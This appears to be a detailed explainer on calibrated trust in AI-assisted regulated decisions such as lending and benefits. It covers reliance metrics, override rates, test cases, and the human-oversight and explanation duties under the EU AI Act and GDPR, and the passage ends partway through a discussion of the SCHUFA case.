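# Designing explainable AI for regulated decisions: explanations, confidence displays and process for calibrated trust

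## What does calibrated trust mean in a regulated decision?

Explainable AI is the field that tries to make the outputs of AI systems understandable to people. It is particularly important to banks, insurers and public agencies, where AI systems now advise staff on loans, insurance, benefits and suspected fraud. The advice is often right but sometimes wrong, so staff have to decide when to follow it. Researchers call trust calibrated when it matches how reliable the system is, both overall and in the case at hand.

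A bank employee is reviewing a personal loan application that a model recommends refusing. Her screen shows 85% confidence and two reasons, a high debt-to-income ratio and a short credit history. The applicant has also sent a letter showing that he paid off his largest debt three weeks ago, but the employee cannot see whether the model's data include that payment. She could override a correct recommendation and lend to someone who will probably not repay, or follow a wrong one and refuse a creditworthy applicant.

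This is a regulated use case, meaning a use of AI in a decision for which the law or a supervisory authority sets conditions, usually because the result can seriously affect a person or the soundness of a firm. The employee is the reviewer, who decides the case with AI advice, and the applicant is the affected person. The provider is the organisation that developed the system, and the deployer is the one that uses it, here the bank. A bank can be both, but many buy their models, and then there may be no one at the bank who knows them well. Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues (2025), in *Managing explanations*, a paper from the Bank for International Settlements, cite a British survey in which half of the respondents only partially understood the AI technologies they used, because third parties supplied the models.

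### Trust and reliance

The idea of calibrated trust comes from human-factors research, the study of how people work with machines, particularly in cockpits, ships and control rooms. *The more you know* (Kraus, 2019) traces it to Muir's work in 1987, which described a state in which a user's trust corresponds exactly to what the system can do. Ten years later, Parasuraman and Riley named two ways this match can fail. Misuse is overreliance on automation, which leads people to stop monitoring it properly. Disuse is neglect of automation that would have helped, and false alarms commonly cause it. When designers set an alarm without considering how rare the condition is, most of the alarms turn out to be false, and operators learn to ignore them. A fraud model that flags claims in a population where few people cheat can easily run into the same problem. Parasuraman and Riley also used the term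 abuse for cases where designers and managers automate a task without regard for the effect on human performance, and leave the operator with whatever work remains.

Lee and See's *Trust in automation* (2004) gave the definition of trust that most later work adopts. Trust is an attitude, the expectation that a system or person will help someone reach their goals when they are uncertain and vulnerable. Reliance is behaviour, in this case whether the reviewer acts on the advice. The paper describes failures caused by too much trust and by too little. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty did not step in when the navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and lost the benefit of them.

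People's reliance on a system does not always match their trust in it, because other factors also affect what they do. Lee and See propose that beliefs about the system shape trust, trust shapes an intention, and people act on that intention only as far as circumstances such as workload and time allow. A loan officer with forty files to clear may follow a recommendation that she distrusts. People's confidence in their own ability also matters a good deal. Operators who rate themselves highly and the system poorly tend to do the work by hand, and an experienced loan officer may overrule even a model that he thinks is quite good.

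Experiments give a rough estimate of the gap between people's reported trust in an AI system and their actual reliance on it. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people's stated reliance correlated only moderately with how often they followed the system's recommendation (r = 0.425), accounting for about 18% of the variation. Stated reliance was lower among participants who drew more on the underlying evidence and higher among those who drew more on the AI's explanations. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on AI advice and concluded that trust ratings do not necessarily show whether people rely on a system correctly. A person may give a high rating to a system because it agrees with them. Most of those experiments used lay participants, so it is less certain how large the gap is among trained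 officials than that it exists.

Designers can also raise trust by means unrelated to accuracy. Lee and See collected studies in which cool colours, a balanced layout or a formal photograph of the author made people trust a website or an article more. If a bank restyled its loan screen this way, its staff might well report more trust in the model even though its error rate had not changed. This is why Lee and See's advice to designers begins with "Design for appropriate trust not greater trust."

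### Trust in the system and trust in one output

A reviewer's trust can match a system's overall accuracy and still be wrong for a particular case. Suppose the loan model is right for 90% of salaried applicants and 65% of self-employed ones, and nine in ten applicants are salaried. Its overall accuracy is then 87.5%. A reviewer who applies that figure to everyone has well-calibrated trust in the system overall, but trusts it far too much for self-employed applicants.

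Lee and See define calibration as the match between trust and capability, and resolution as how finely trust responds to differences in capability. Resolution is poor if a reviewer's trust hardly changes when accuracy falls from 95% to 60%. Their third term, specificity, is the degree to which trust attaches to a particular function or moment instead of to the system as a whole. People's trust can be fairly specific. In experiments with simulated plants, a fault in one automatic controller lowered operators' trust in that controller but not in similar, independent ones. However, the operators could see which controller had failed. A loan officer usually sees only one model, and she has little reason to trust it differently for salaried and self-employed applicants unless the screen or her training distinguishes them.

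### The four outcomes

Advice is right or wrong, and the reviewer follows it or rejects it, which gives four outcomes.

| | Reviewer follows the advice | Reviewer rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Advice is right | Correct reliance | Under-reliance |
| Advice is wrong | Over-reliance | Correct rejection |

Researchers speak of appropriate reliance when a person follows good advice and rejects bad advice because they can tell the two apart. More trust does not produce this ability. Suppose a model recommends granting or refusing each of 100 applications and is right on 80. A reviewer who cannot tell right recommendations from wrong ones follows 70% of each kind. She follows 56 right recommendations and 14 wrong ones, and rejects 24 right and 6 wrong, so she decides 62 cases correctly. If a training course raises her trust and she follows 90% of each kind, she decides 74 cases correctly.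 Under-reliance (rejecting right recommendations) falls from 24 cases to 8, but over-reliance (following wrong ones) rises from 14 to 18, so four more applicants get the wrong decision because she followed the model.

If the reviewer followed every recommendation, she would reach 80, the same as the model without her. She can do better than the model only if more than half of the recommendations she rejects are wrong. An organisation that employs reviewers to catch the model's errors needs them to be selective in this way, and general trust in the system cannot make them so.

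In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2025) observed this pattern among medical doctors recruited online. In each of 30 cases, the doctor gave a diagnosis, saw a simulated AI assistant's diagnosis and stated confidence, gave a final answer, learned the correct diagnosis, and rated their trust in the assistant. When trust was high, doctors accepted 26% of the assistant's wrong diagnoses, compared with 8% when trust was lower. When trust was low, they rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses, compared with 40% otherwise. Each condition had only 20 doctors, and the experiment did not manipulate trust in this comparison, so the figures do not prove that trust caused the difference. The doctors also learned the right answer after every case, an advantage loan officers lack because a bank never finds out whether an applicant it refused would have repaid the loan.

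Design features can trade one kind of error for another in the same way. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), participants given example-based explanations were more likely to switch to correct advice than those given feature-based explanations, but less likely to keep their own correct judgement when the advice was wrong. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports that explanations improved appropriate reliance by 2 to 4 percentage points, but their effect on following the advice did not measurably differ between right and wrong advice. A small overall gain like this can appear whenever a system is right more often than wrong, even if nobody has become better at spotting its mistakes.

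If the loan officer had already decided on refusal before she looked at the recommendation, her refusal agrees with the advice but was not influenced by it. Counting only final agreement would treat this coincidence as reliance. Raees and Papangelis therefore add the person's first judgement to the advice and the final decision, which gives eight combinations instead of four.

### Explanation, confidence display and process

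To get more of the two correct outcomes, an organisation can change the explanation that accompanies the advice, the confidence display, or the process, meaning the order of work.

Confidence is the system's stated probability that its output in this case is correct. The 85% on the loan officer's screen is useful to her only if about 85% of the recommendations with that figure prove right. This agreement is called probability calibration, and it is a property of the system, whereas calibrated trust is a property of the person. Process includes whether the reviewer reads the file before or after she sees the recommendation, and whether she must record her own view first.

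Some models need no separate explanation because a person can trace how they get from the inputs to the result. Such an inherently interpretable model may be a short decision tree, which sorts applicants by a series of if-then questions, or a linear regression, which adds up weighted inputs. Larger models are harder to trace, and Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite a theory that people can take in only about seven rules at once.

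For more complex models, developers usually add an explanation after the model produces its output. Feature attribution assigns each input a share of that output. Two common methods are SHAP, which uses a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result among players, and LIME, which alters the inputs slightly, reruns the model and fits a simple model to the results near the original case. An insurance customer might learn that driving history accounted for 40% of the influence on the premium, vehicle type for 30% and location for 20%.

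A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the inputs, ideally the smallest, that would have changed the result. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues quote the example of a lender that rejected an applicant with an income of £30,000 but would have accepted them with an income of £45,000.

An example-based explanation shows the reviewer similar past cases and their outcomes. A loan officer might see three past borrowers with incomes and debts similar to her applicant's, two of whom defaulted. She then has to judge whether the three borrowers resemble her applicant in the ways that matter.

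A rule-based explanation states conditions under which the model gives a certain result, for instance refusal whenever debts exceed 45% of income and the credit history is shorter than two years. When the model is complex, such a rule is an approximation and will not hold in every case.

Any post hoc explanation may misdescribe the model. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues list this among the known limits of such techniques, along with instability, where a small change in the data produces a very different explanation. They use "interpretability" for the degree to which a person can understand a model's inner workings and "explainability" for the degree to which a person can be given an explanation of its output. Other bodies define the terms differently, and some reverse them.

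The types also answer different questions. *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (Zhang, An and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 100 articles, describes a scheme that sorts explanations by what the user wants to know: why, why not, what if, or how to. It also separates global explanations, which describe a model's general behaviour, from local ones, which concern a single result. For the loan officer with the letter, a local attribution is quite useful. If it shows that the debt ratio contributed most to the recommendation, she knows that the repayment could overturn it and that she should check whether the model's data included the repayment.

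### What each audience uses an explanation for

Reviewers use an explanation to decide whether to follow the advice in one case. They need an explanation specific to that case that they can check against the file in the time they have. They are easy to overlook. *Explainable AI in Finance* (2025), from CFA Institute, the professional body for investment analysts, sets out the needs of six audiences, including traders and portfolio managers, auditors, and retail customers, but has no separate entry for the employee who decides a loan. CFA Institute adds that most explanation tools serve technical users, so a loan officer may well get a chart designed for debugging.

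People affected by a decision want to know the reasons for it, whether it rests on a mistake, and what they could change or challenge. A counterfactual in plain words often helps them more than a list of weights. Developers use explanations to find faults, such as a model using postcode as a proxy for ethnicity. They examine the whole model as well as single outputs.

Supervisors have to establish whether an institution understands and controls its model, so they mostly want an explanation of the model as a whole and supporting documents. How closely they look depends on what is at stake. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues report that FINMA, the Swiss financial supervisor, looked more closely at explainability where firms had to justify decisions to clients, investors, employees, auditors or FINMA itself. They also report that FINMA assessed what drives an application and how it behaves under different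 conditions.

These needs differ enough that researchers now study the audiences separately. For *Design Principles for Explainable AI in Finance*, Kreiterling interviewed 24 people from nine European countries about lending and buy-now-pay-later platforms, and divided them into retail users, advisors, developers, risk officers and regulators.

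## How can an organisation measure whether trust is calibrated?

An organisation can ask reviewers how much they trust a system, count how often they agree with it, check how many of their final decisions are right, or look at what they do when its advice differs from their own judgement. Researchers use different combinations of these measures. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 16 reported the accuracy of final decisions, 13 a rate of over-reliance, 8 a rate of under-reliance and 8 the share of decisions that matched the advice. Twenty also asked participants for ratings, such as trust in the system or confidence in their own decisions. The choice of measure matters because the same reviewers can do well on one and badly on another.

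### Trust questionnaires

A typical trust questionnaire asks people how strongly they agree with a few statements. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) used four, including "I think I can trust the AI", each rated on a seven-point scale. Questionnaires are cheap, and a sudden drop in scores can alert a manager to a problem. However, trust scores can't be compared directly with the system's performance. If loan officers give a model 5 out of 7 on average and the model is right 80% of the time, nobody can tell from those figures whether their trust is too high or too low.

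Trust scores can also stay the same while behaviour changes. In an experiment by Schemmer and colleagues, 200 people recruited online judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, first alone and then with a model's advice. Half of them also saw which words had influenced the model. Average trust was almost the same in both groups (4.40 with the words, 4.45 without), but people who saw the words switched from a wrong judgement to correct advice in 39% of the cases where they could, compared with 30% in the other group. Participants with higher trust scores were slightly more likely to switch to correct advice and slightly less likely to resist wrong advice. A higher score could therefore mean better or worse decisions, depending on how often the model was wrong.

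Asking users how accurate they expect the model to be comes closer to measuring calibration. A bank can ask its loan officers how many of 100 recommendations they expect to be right for salaried applicants, and how many for self-employed ones, then compare their answers with the model's record. If the true figures are 90 and 65 and an officer answers 88 to both, the bank knows her training should cover the model's lower accuracy for self-employed applicants. She may still not act on what she knows, because workload and other pressures also affect how much she relies on the model.

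### Agreement and accuracy in 200 cases

Suppose a bank tries two screen designs on the same 200 yes-or-no loan cases, with equally able reviewers. Each reviewer records a first judgement, sees the model's recommendation and then decides. The first judgement and the recommendation are both right in 115 cases and both wrong in 15. Only the model is right in 45 cases, and only the reviewer in 25. The model alone would get 160 cases right (80%), and the reviewers alone 140 (70%).

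With Design A, reviewers switch to the model's answer in 40 of the 45 cases where only the model is right, but keep their own answer in just 5 of the 25 where only they are right. With Design B, they switch in 33 of the 45 and keep their own answer in 19 of the 25. The example assumes that reviewers never change an answer that matches the model's. The table shows the usual measures, most of them as He, Kuiper and Gadiraju (2023) define them in *Knowing About Knowing*.

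| Measure | Calculation | Design A | Design B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | Final decisions that match the advice, out of all decisions | 190 of 200 (95%) | 169 of 200 (84.5%) |
| Switching | Switches to the advice, out of all first disagreements | 60 of 70 (86%) | 39 of 70 (56%) |
| Accuracy | Right final decisions, out of all decisions | 160 of 200 (80%) | 167 of 200 (83.5%) |
| Accuracy after disagreement | Right final decisions, out of all first disagreements | 45 of 70 (64%) | 52 of 70 (74%) |
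| Relative AI reliance | Switches to right advice, out of cases with a wrong first judgement and right advice | 40 of 45 (89%) | 33 of 45 (73%) |
| Relative self-reliance | Judgements kept, out of cases with a right first judgement and wrong advice | 5 of 25 (20%) | 19 of 25 (76%) |

Design B's reviewers agree with the model less often than Design A's, by more than ten points, but they decide seven more cases correctly. They reject right advice in 12 cases, compared with 5 under Design A, and reject wrong advice in 19, compared with 5. If the bank chose the design with the higher agreement, it would pick Design A and pay for reviewers who are only as accurate as the model alone.

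The last two rows are measures proposed by Schemmer and colleagues, relative self-reliance (RSR) and relative AI reliance (RAIR). Reviewers improve on the model only if most of the advice they reject is wrong, a condition that Schemmer and colleagues express as a formula: RSR × IA > (1 − RAIR) × CA. IA is the number of cases with a right first judgement and wrong advice, and CA is the number with a wrong first judgement and right advice. Design A fails because 5 is not greater than 5, and Design B passes with 19 against 12. Schemmer and colleagues call reliance appropriate only if the result beats both the model alone and the person alone. This standard is demanding. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* cites an analysis of 106 experiments in which people with AI advice did worse on average than the better of the person alone and the model alone.

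Accuracy is a better guide than agreement, but a manager who knows only the accuracy cannot tell what to fix. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, imagine a model that is right 70% of the time and reviewers who follow half of its recommendations at random, which gives an accuracy of 50%. Two different changes to the screen each raise accuracy to 60%. After the first, reviewers follow only 30% of the recommendations, all of them correct, but also reject many other correct ones. After the second, they follow 90%, and the 10% they reject are all correct. The gain in the second case comes only from following more recommendations, and it would disappear if the model got worse.

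### Why published rates of over-reliance differ

Researchers do not agree on what counts as over-reliance. Raees and Papangelis found ten studies that count any acceptance of wrong advice as over-reliance. Another ten, following Schemmer and colleagues, count only cases where the person was right at first and then switched to the wrong advice. The remaining two classify every combination of first judgement, advice and final decision by whether the outcome was beneficial or detrimental.

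The disagreement is mostly about cases like the 15 in which the reviewer and the model were both wrong. Schemmer and colleagues exclude them, as does *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025), because the shared answer may be a coincidence. For Design B, over-reliance is 52.5% if the bank counts all 40 wrong recommendations, of which reviewers accepted 21. It is 24% if the bank counts only the 25 wrong recommendations where the reviewer was initially right, of which reviewers accepted 6. One formula in the appendix of Raees and Papangelis divides those 6 by all 70 cases in which the reviewer and the model initially disagreed, which gives 8.6%. An agency that compares products by their over-reliance rates should check which cases are in each rate's denominator.

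Both main definitions are useful. A bank that wants to know whether a screen misleads its staff should count only the cases where they would otherwise have been right. An audit of harm should include all the wrong decisions, because a wrongly refused applicant has the same complaint whether the model misled the reviewer or the reviewer was wrong from the start.

According to *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025), researchers have reported overreliance and underreliance separately, added them, taken their ratio or treated them as two dimensions. An organisation should report them separately, because a sum can stay the same while one error replaces the other, and the two may need different remedies.

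Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* that the usual definition of appropriate reliance lacks a statistical basis and can lead to contradictions. They define reliance as the probability that a person follows the advice, and distinguish the loss from following it too often or too rarely from the loss caused by failing to tell which cases call for following it. The reviewer in the earlier example, who followed 70% of the advice whether it was right or wrong, decided 18 fewer cases correctly than the model alone, entirely because they followed the advice too rarely.

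Guo and colleagues compare people with a rational decision-maker who faces the same task, and score the decisions of both by expected payoff. The rational decision-maker's score is a more realistic target than 100%, because some errors cannot be detected from the file. Scoring by payoff also lets an agency weight mistakes differently. An accuracy score counts a wrongful refusal of disability benefit the same as a small overpayment, which few agencies would accept.

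### Small numbers and first judgements

The two reliance rates are each calculated from far fewer cases than the total. Design B's rate of 19 in 25 has a 95% margin of error of about 17 points, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 59% to 93%. To reduce the margin to 5 points, the bank would need about 280 cases in which only the reviewer was right. Because one file in eight is such a case, the bank would need more than 2,200 files. The calculation also assumes that cases are independent. If a few reviewers decide most of them, the real margin is wider.

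Even so, 200 cases are enough to show that the two designs differ in relative self-reliance, where the gap is 56 points. The 3.5-point gap in accuracy is too small to confirm with that many cases, because it could easily have arisen by chance if the bank had tested the designs on separate samples.

Both rates also require people to record a judgement before they see the advice, which changes the task. Twenty of the 22 experiments in the review by Raees and Papangelis used this two-step procedure at least in part. Schemmer and colleagues warn that people who have already worked through a case alone may react differently to advice. They may over-rely on it less, or they may cling to their first answer. Schoeffer and colleagues add that many real decisions include no independent judgement before the advice appears. If a bank measures reliance this way but drops the first step in daily work,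 its reviewers may accept more wrong advice than they did in the test.

The bank can get around this problem by recording first judgements in only a random sample of files. It can also give the same files to comparable reviewers who see no advice, which shows how the advice changes the group's decisions but not whether an individual reviewer switched. Schemmer and colleagues suggest using a statistical model to predict what a person would have decided unaided, though they describe this too as an approximation.

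### When nobody knows the right answer

An organisation can measure accuracy and appropriate reliance only if it can find out which decisions were right. In lending it often cannot, because refused applicants never get the chance to repay. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem, because earlier decisions determine which cases have a known outcome.

The problem affects the two kinds of override unequally. Suppose that in 14 of Design B's 31 overrides the reviewer granted a loan that the model would have refused, and in the other 17 she refused one that it would have granted. The bank will eventually see whether the 14 loans are repaid, but it will never learn whether the 17 would have been. The 14 loans also don't show how good the model's refusals are in general, because the reviewer picked those applicants for a reason, perhaps a letter about a repaid debt. To find out, the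 bank could lend to a small random sample of the applicants it would normally refuse, but it would then be lending to some that it expects to default.

A decision to lend to a borrower with a 5% risk of default is still reasonable if the borrower later defaults. A single default is therefore weak evidence about the reviewer who approved the loan, so the bank has to judge groups of similar loans.

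Public agencies have a related problem because they mostly find fraud where they look for it. Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging the gap*, describe how this happens in policing. A model sends more officers to certain districts, they make more arrests there whatever the true crime rate, and the new data appear to confirm the model. If a benefits office measured its reviewers against fraud cases found this way, a reviewer who dismissed an unfounded alert would get credit only if someone investigated the claim and cleared it.

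Every closed file contains a decision, but the official who made it may have been wrong, so an organisation should not assume that past decisions are the correct answers. Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues warn that historical data can contain institutional and cultural biases. If officials used to refuse self-employed claimants too readily and a model learned from their decisions, a reviewer who corrected the model would count as mistaken when measured against those decisions. Successful appeals reveal some errors, but only among people who appealed. For decisions that depend on legal entitlement, an agency can ask two or more experienced officials to decide a sample of files again without seeing the advice or the earlier result. Where they disagree, the agency should treat the correct answer as unknown.

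### Test cases with known answers

An organisation can avoid part of this problem by adding test cases to reviewers' normal work. It takes files whose right answer it has established independently, changes the identifying details, attaches the model's advice and mixes them into the queue. The reviewers know that such files exist but not which ones. The organisation removes each file after the decision, before it can lead to a payment or a refusal.

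The main advantage of test cases is that the organisation controls how often the advice is wrong. Schemmer and colleagues used a model that was 86% accurate, but they chose the hotel reviews in their experiment so that half of the advice was wrong, which gave them enough errors to study. In a real office that proportion would make reviewers suspicious of the system, so test cases should be rare and spread over several months. If 40 reviewers each receive five files with wrong advice, the organisation has 200 observations, and a rate of 76% has a margin of error of about 6 percentage points.

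A second group can decide the same files without advice. This provides the comparison with uninfluenced human decisions that *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* calls for, and nobody has to record a first judgement. If 80% of unaided reviewers decide the files correctly but only 50% of those who see wrong advice do, the advice has led to 30 fewer correct decisions in every 100. The organisation should make the same comparison for files with correct advice, or it will miss under-reliance.

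The choice of files affects what the test can measure. Schemmer and colleagues distinguish systematic errors, which people can learn to recognise, from random ones, which they cannot. The test should mostly use errors that a careful reviewer could detect from the file, such as a missing repayment or an income entered twice. It should also include the groups for whom the model performs worst. Loan files are a problem because the bank knows the outcome only for applicants it approved.

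Test results also go out of date. Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues give the example of an unemployment prediction model that becomes less accurate as the labour market changes, and note that people adapt to evade fraud detection. Reviewers whose trust matched the old accuracy will then trust the model too much, although their own behaviour has not changed. The organisation should repeat the test after every major model update and whenever the population or the rules change.

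### How to read override rates

Most organisations will have override rates long before they have any of these measures, because the software logs them. The override rate is the share of recommendations that reviewers reject, which is 5% for Design A and 15.5% for Design B. On its own, it is very weak evidence of quality. Schoeffer and colleagues calculated the range of accuracy possible at any given rate. With a model that is right 80% of the time, overriding 5% of its advice can produce an accuracy from 75% to 85%, and overriding 15.5% can produce one from 64.5% to 95.5%.

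An override rate is more informative when the organisation also knows the model's error rate. In the 200 cases, the model is wrong 40 times. Design A's reviewers override it only 10 times, so they must have accepted at least 30 wrong recommendations, and the true number is 35. If they had overridden 60 recommendations, at least 20 of those recommendations would have been correct. Even an override rate equal to the error rate does not prove that reviewers are catching the errors, because some of the recommendations they override may be correct.

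A very low override rate may mean that the model is excellent, that reviewers reached the same conclusions independently, or that they are approving whatever appears on the screen. The log looks the same in all three cases. Changes in the rate over time, and differences between teams that receive similar files, are more useful because they show a manager where to look. A minimum quota of overrides would be a mistake, since reviewers can meet it by rejecting good advice.

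To find out more, the organisation has to examine individual decisions. Many audits would start with the overrides, which were right in 19 of 31 cases with Design B and 5 of 10 with Design A. Auditing only the overrides would miss every wrong recommendation that a reviewer accepted, so the auditor should also draw a random sample of accepted recommendations and have someone decide those files again without seeing the advice. In a sample of 50, the auditor could expect to find about nine wrong decisions with Design A and about six with Design B.

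## What do laws and supervisors require of explanations and human oversight?

The European Union has some of the most detailed rules on explanations and human oversight. Its AI Act requires providers of certain systems to make human oversight possible and deployers to assign capable people to it. The Act also gives affected people a right to an explanation. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that a computer makes alone. US law has fewer rules on oversight, but it requires a lender that refuses credit to give specific reasons.

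### Which systems the AI Act covers

The Act's main duties apply only to high-risk systems. Annex III lists the high-risk uses, including systems that public authorities use to evaluate people's eligibility for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim those benefits. It also lists systems that evaluate a person's creditworthiness, and those that assess risk or set prices in life and health insurance. Car insurance and loans to companies are not on the list.

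The entry on credit exempts systems that detect financial fraud, but the entry on benefits does not. The European Commission's *Essential Services* gives the example of a system that flags sickness benefit applications for possible fraud. The Commission treats it as high-risk even though a case handler investigates each flag, because a flag can lead to delay, suspension or refusal. A benefits office may therefore have duties that a bank with a similar fraud model does not.

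Small differences in function also affect whether a system is high-risk. A chatbot that answers a case handler's legal questions about a particular claim is high-risk, but one that only retrieves facts, such as the claimant's age, is exempt if the case handler reviews them. A tool that summarises medical reports is also exempt if the case handler reviews the summaries. These exemptions come from Article 6(3), which covers narrow procedural and preparatory tasks. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), a provider that uses the exemption must document its assessment and register the system, and it cannot use the exemption for a system that profiles people.

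*Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) criticises this arrangement for ignoring automation bias, the tendency to favour automated advice over contrary evidence. The provider assesses its own system before launch, and no authority checks the assessment in advance. A summary may leave out a diagnosis and a busy case handler may not open the original report, in which case the tool is exempt on the basis of a check that nobody carried out.

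Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a system can be high-risk even if a person makes the final decision. A bank therefore could not avoid the Act by putting a loan officer between the model and the applicant. The Commission published the draft on 19 May 2026, and the consultation closed in July. Legal 500 reported on 20 November 2026 that the Commission had not yet adopted the guidelines.

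### When the duties apply

The EU AI Act's main duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, delayed them partly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the systems in Annex III, which are mostly standalone, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices and lifts. The National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness* describes the core requirements as unchanged.

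A high-risk system already in use on the relevant date comes under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A bank that introduces a loan model in early 2027 could therefore use it for years without these duties. However, banks retrain such models regularly, and it is unclear when retraining counts as a significant design change. Systems intended for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

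Providers also lack most of the technical standards meant to help them. If a system conforms to an official harmonised standard, the Act presumes that it meets the corresponding requirements. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026, records that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They have since published one standard, on quality management, and are still developing the rest. For now, providers have to work out for themselves what effective human oversight involves.

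The start date of the right to an explanation is less clear. Article 113 makes 2 August 2026 the general starting date but postpones Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III. The right is in Article 86, in Chapter IX, so on a literal reading it already applies. However, it covers only decisions based on high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk are in the postponed sections. A bank could therefore argue that it has no high-risk system until December 2027. It is safer to prepare now to answer requests.

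### Who owes what to whom

| Duty | Who owes it | To whom | Article |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions that allow correct interpretation and use of the output | Provider | Deployer | 13 |
| A system that people can effectively oversee | Provider | Deployer and its reviewers | 14 |
| Oversight by people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support | Deployer | No named recipient | 26(2) |
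| Reports of risks and serious incidents | Deployer | Provider and authorities | 26(5) |
| Notice that a high-risk system is in use | Deployer | Affected person | 26(11) |
| Explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision | Deployer | Affected person | 86 |

Under Article 14 of the EU AI Act, in the European Commission's consolidated text, reviewers must be able, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to understand the system's capacities and limitations, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or override it, and stop the system. Article 13 supports this by requiring instructions that state the system's accuracy and, where appropriate, its performance for specific groups. A bank should therefore normally learn from the provider if its loan model is less accurate for self-employed applicants.

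The provider can build oversight measures into the system, such as an on-screen warning, or specify measures for the deployer to carry out, such as a limit on the number of files per day. Article 26 requires the deployer to use the system according to the provider's instructions and to ensure that any input data it controls are relevant and sufficiently representative. A bank that gives its model debt figures from before an applicant's last repayment may well fail to meet the data requirement.

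The deployer must monitor the system and suspend its use if it has reason to think the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. Banks and insurers meet the monitoring duty by complying with the governance rules in EU financial services law.

Deployers must also keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. Six months is too short for a lender that wants to compare overrides with repayments, because many borrowers default later. The logs might also omit the reviewer's first judgement. An organisation that wants to measure reliance should decide separately what to record and how long to keep it within the limits of data protection law.

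Article 86 gives the affected person a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" from the deployer. It applies when the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The explanation has to cover the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision, so a chart of the model's inputs would not be enough. A refused applicant should learn, for example, that a model recommended refusal, that a loan officer reviewed the recommendation, and that the debt ratio was the main reason. The provider has no duty to give the applicant this explanation, so a bank that buys its model should make sure the contract entitles it to the information it needs to answer.

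### Does the Act address the causes of automation bias?

Laux and Ruschemeier believe that Article 14 is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias, automation bias. They argue that it gives providers a duty they cannot fulfil alone. Psychologists have linked automation bias to the screen, but also to tiredness, workload, the difficulty of the task, training, accountability and the people around the reviewer. The provider controls the screen and the instructions, while the deployer controls most of the rest. Yet Article 14 mentions automation bias only in requiring the provider to help reviewers be aware of it, and Article 26, on deployers' duties, does not mention it.

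Awareness of automation bias is also a weak goal. Article 14 requires oversight to be effective, so Laux and Ruschemeier reject the reading that a provider complies just by displaying a notice about the bias, even if reviewers go on accepting wrong advice at the same rate. They also warn that a provider could protect itself by filling the screen with doubts about the output, which would lead reviewers to reject good advice. The deployer and the affected persons would bear the consequences.

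The deployer's duties address part of this criticism. Article 26 requires reviewers to have "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support", and enough time per file can reasonably count as support. If a loan officer needs her manager's signature to override the model but not to agree with it, the bank has arguably given her too little authority. Laux and Ruschemeier themselves think it plausible that deployers must address automation bias as far as they control its causes.

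The provider's instructions can also bring workplace causes under the Act, which gives a second route. If the instructions set a maximum number of files per day, the deployer has to respect it. But a company that sells loan software has little reason to set such limits for its customers, and it may not know how their offices work. Article 26 also leaves deployers free to organise their own resources when they carry out the provider's oversight measures. The Act therefore covers workload and authority only in general terms. It addresses interface design more directly, since Article 14 requires suitable interface tools, but it sets no test for them.

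The Omnibus weakened one related duty. Providers and deployers previously had to ensure that their staff had sufficient AI literacy, meaning the knowledge to use AI systems properly. They now have to take measures to support it, but Legal 500 points out that they do not have to guarantee any specific level. Article 26 still separately requires that people who oversee a high-risk system have the necessary training.

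Enforcement will be difficult whoever holds the duty. A single wrong decision rarely proves automation bias, because a careful reviewer can make the same mistake. Re-creating the office in an experiment would usually be too slow and expensive for a court case. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on expert witnesses, who could examine the training material or check time stamps to find decisions that took only a few seconds.

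Sometimes the parties will disagree about what the right decision was. Laux and Ruschemeier give the example of a recruitment system whose provider considers it fair if every group's selection rate is at least 80% of the highest group's. The system selects 30% of the women and 40% of the men, a ratio of 75%. A reviewer who accepts the result has ignored the provider's threshold, but EU discrimination law does not use that threshold, so she has not necessarily made a mistake.

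### When a score counts as a decision

The GDPR already applies to these decisions, whether or not the system counts as high-risk. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that rests solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. If the organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person can still demand human intervention, put their point of view and contest the decision.

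Article 22 may apply to a lender even when an employee makes the final decision. In the SCHUFA case (C-634/21), a lender refused an applicant a loan, and she asked SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculates the probability that a person will repay, how it had arrived at her score. The agency replied that it only supplied scores and that its customers made the decisions. The Court of Justice of the European Union rejected this argument in December 2023.

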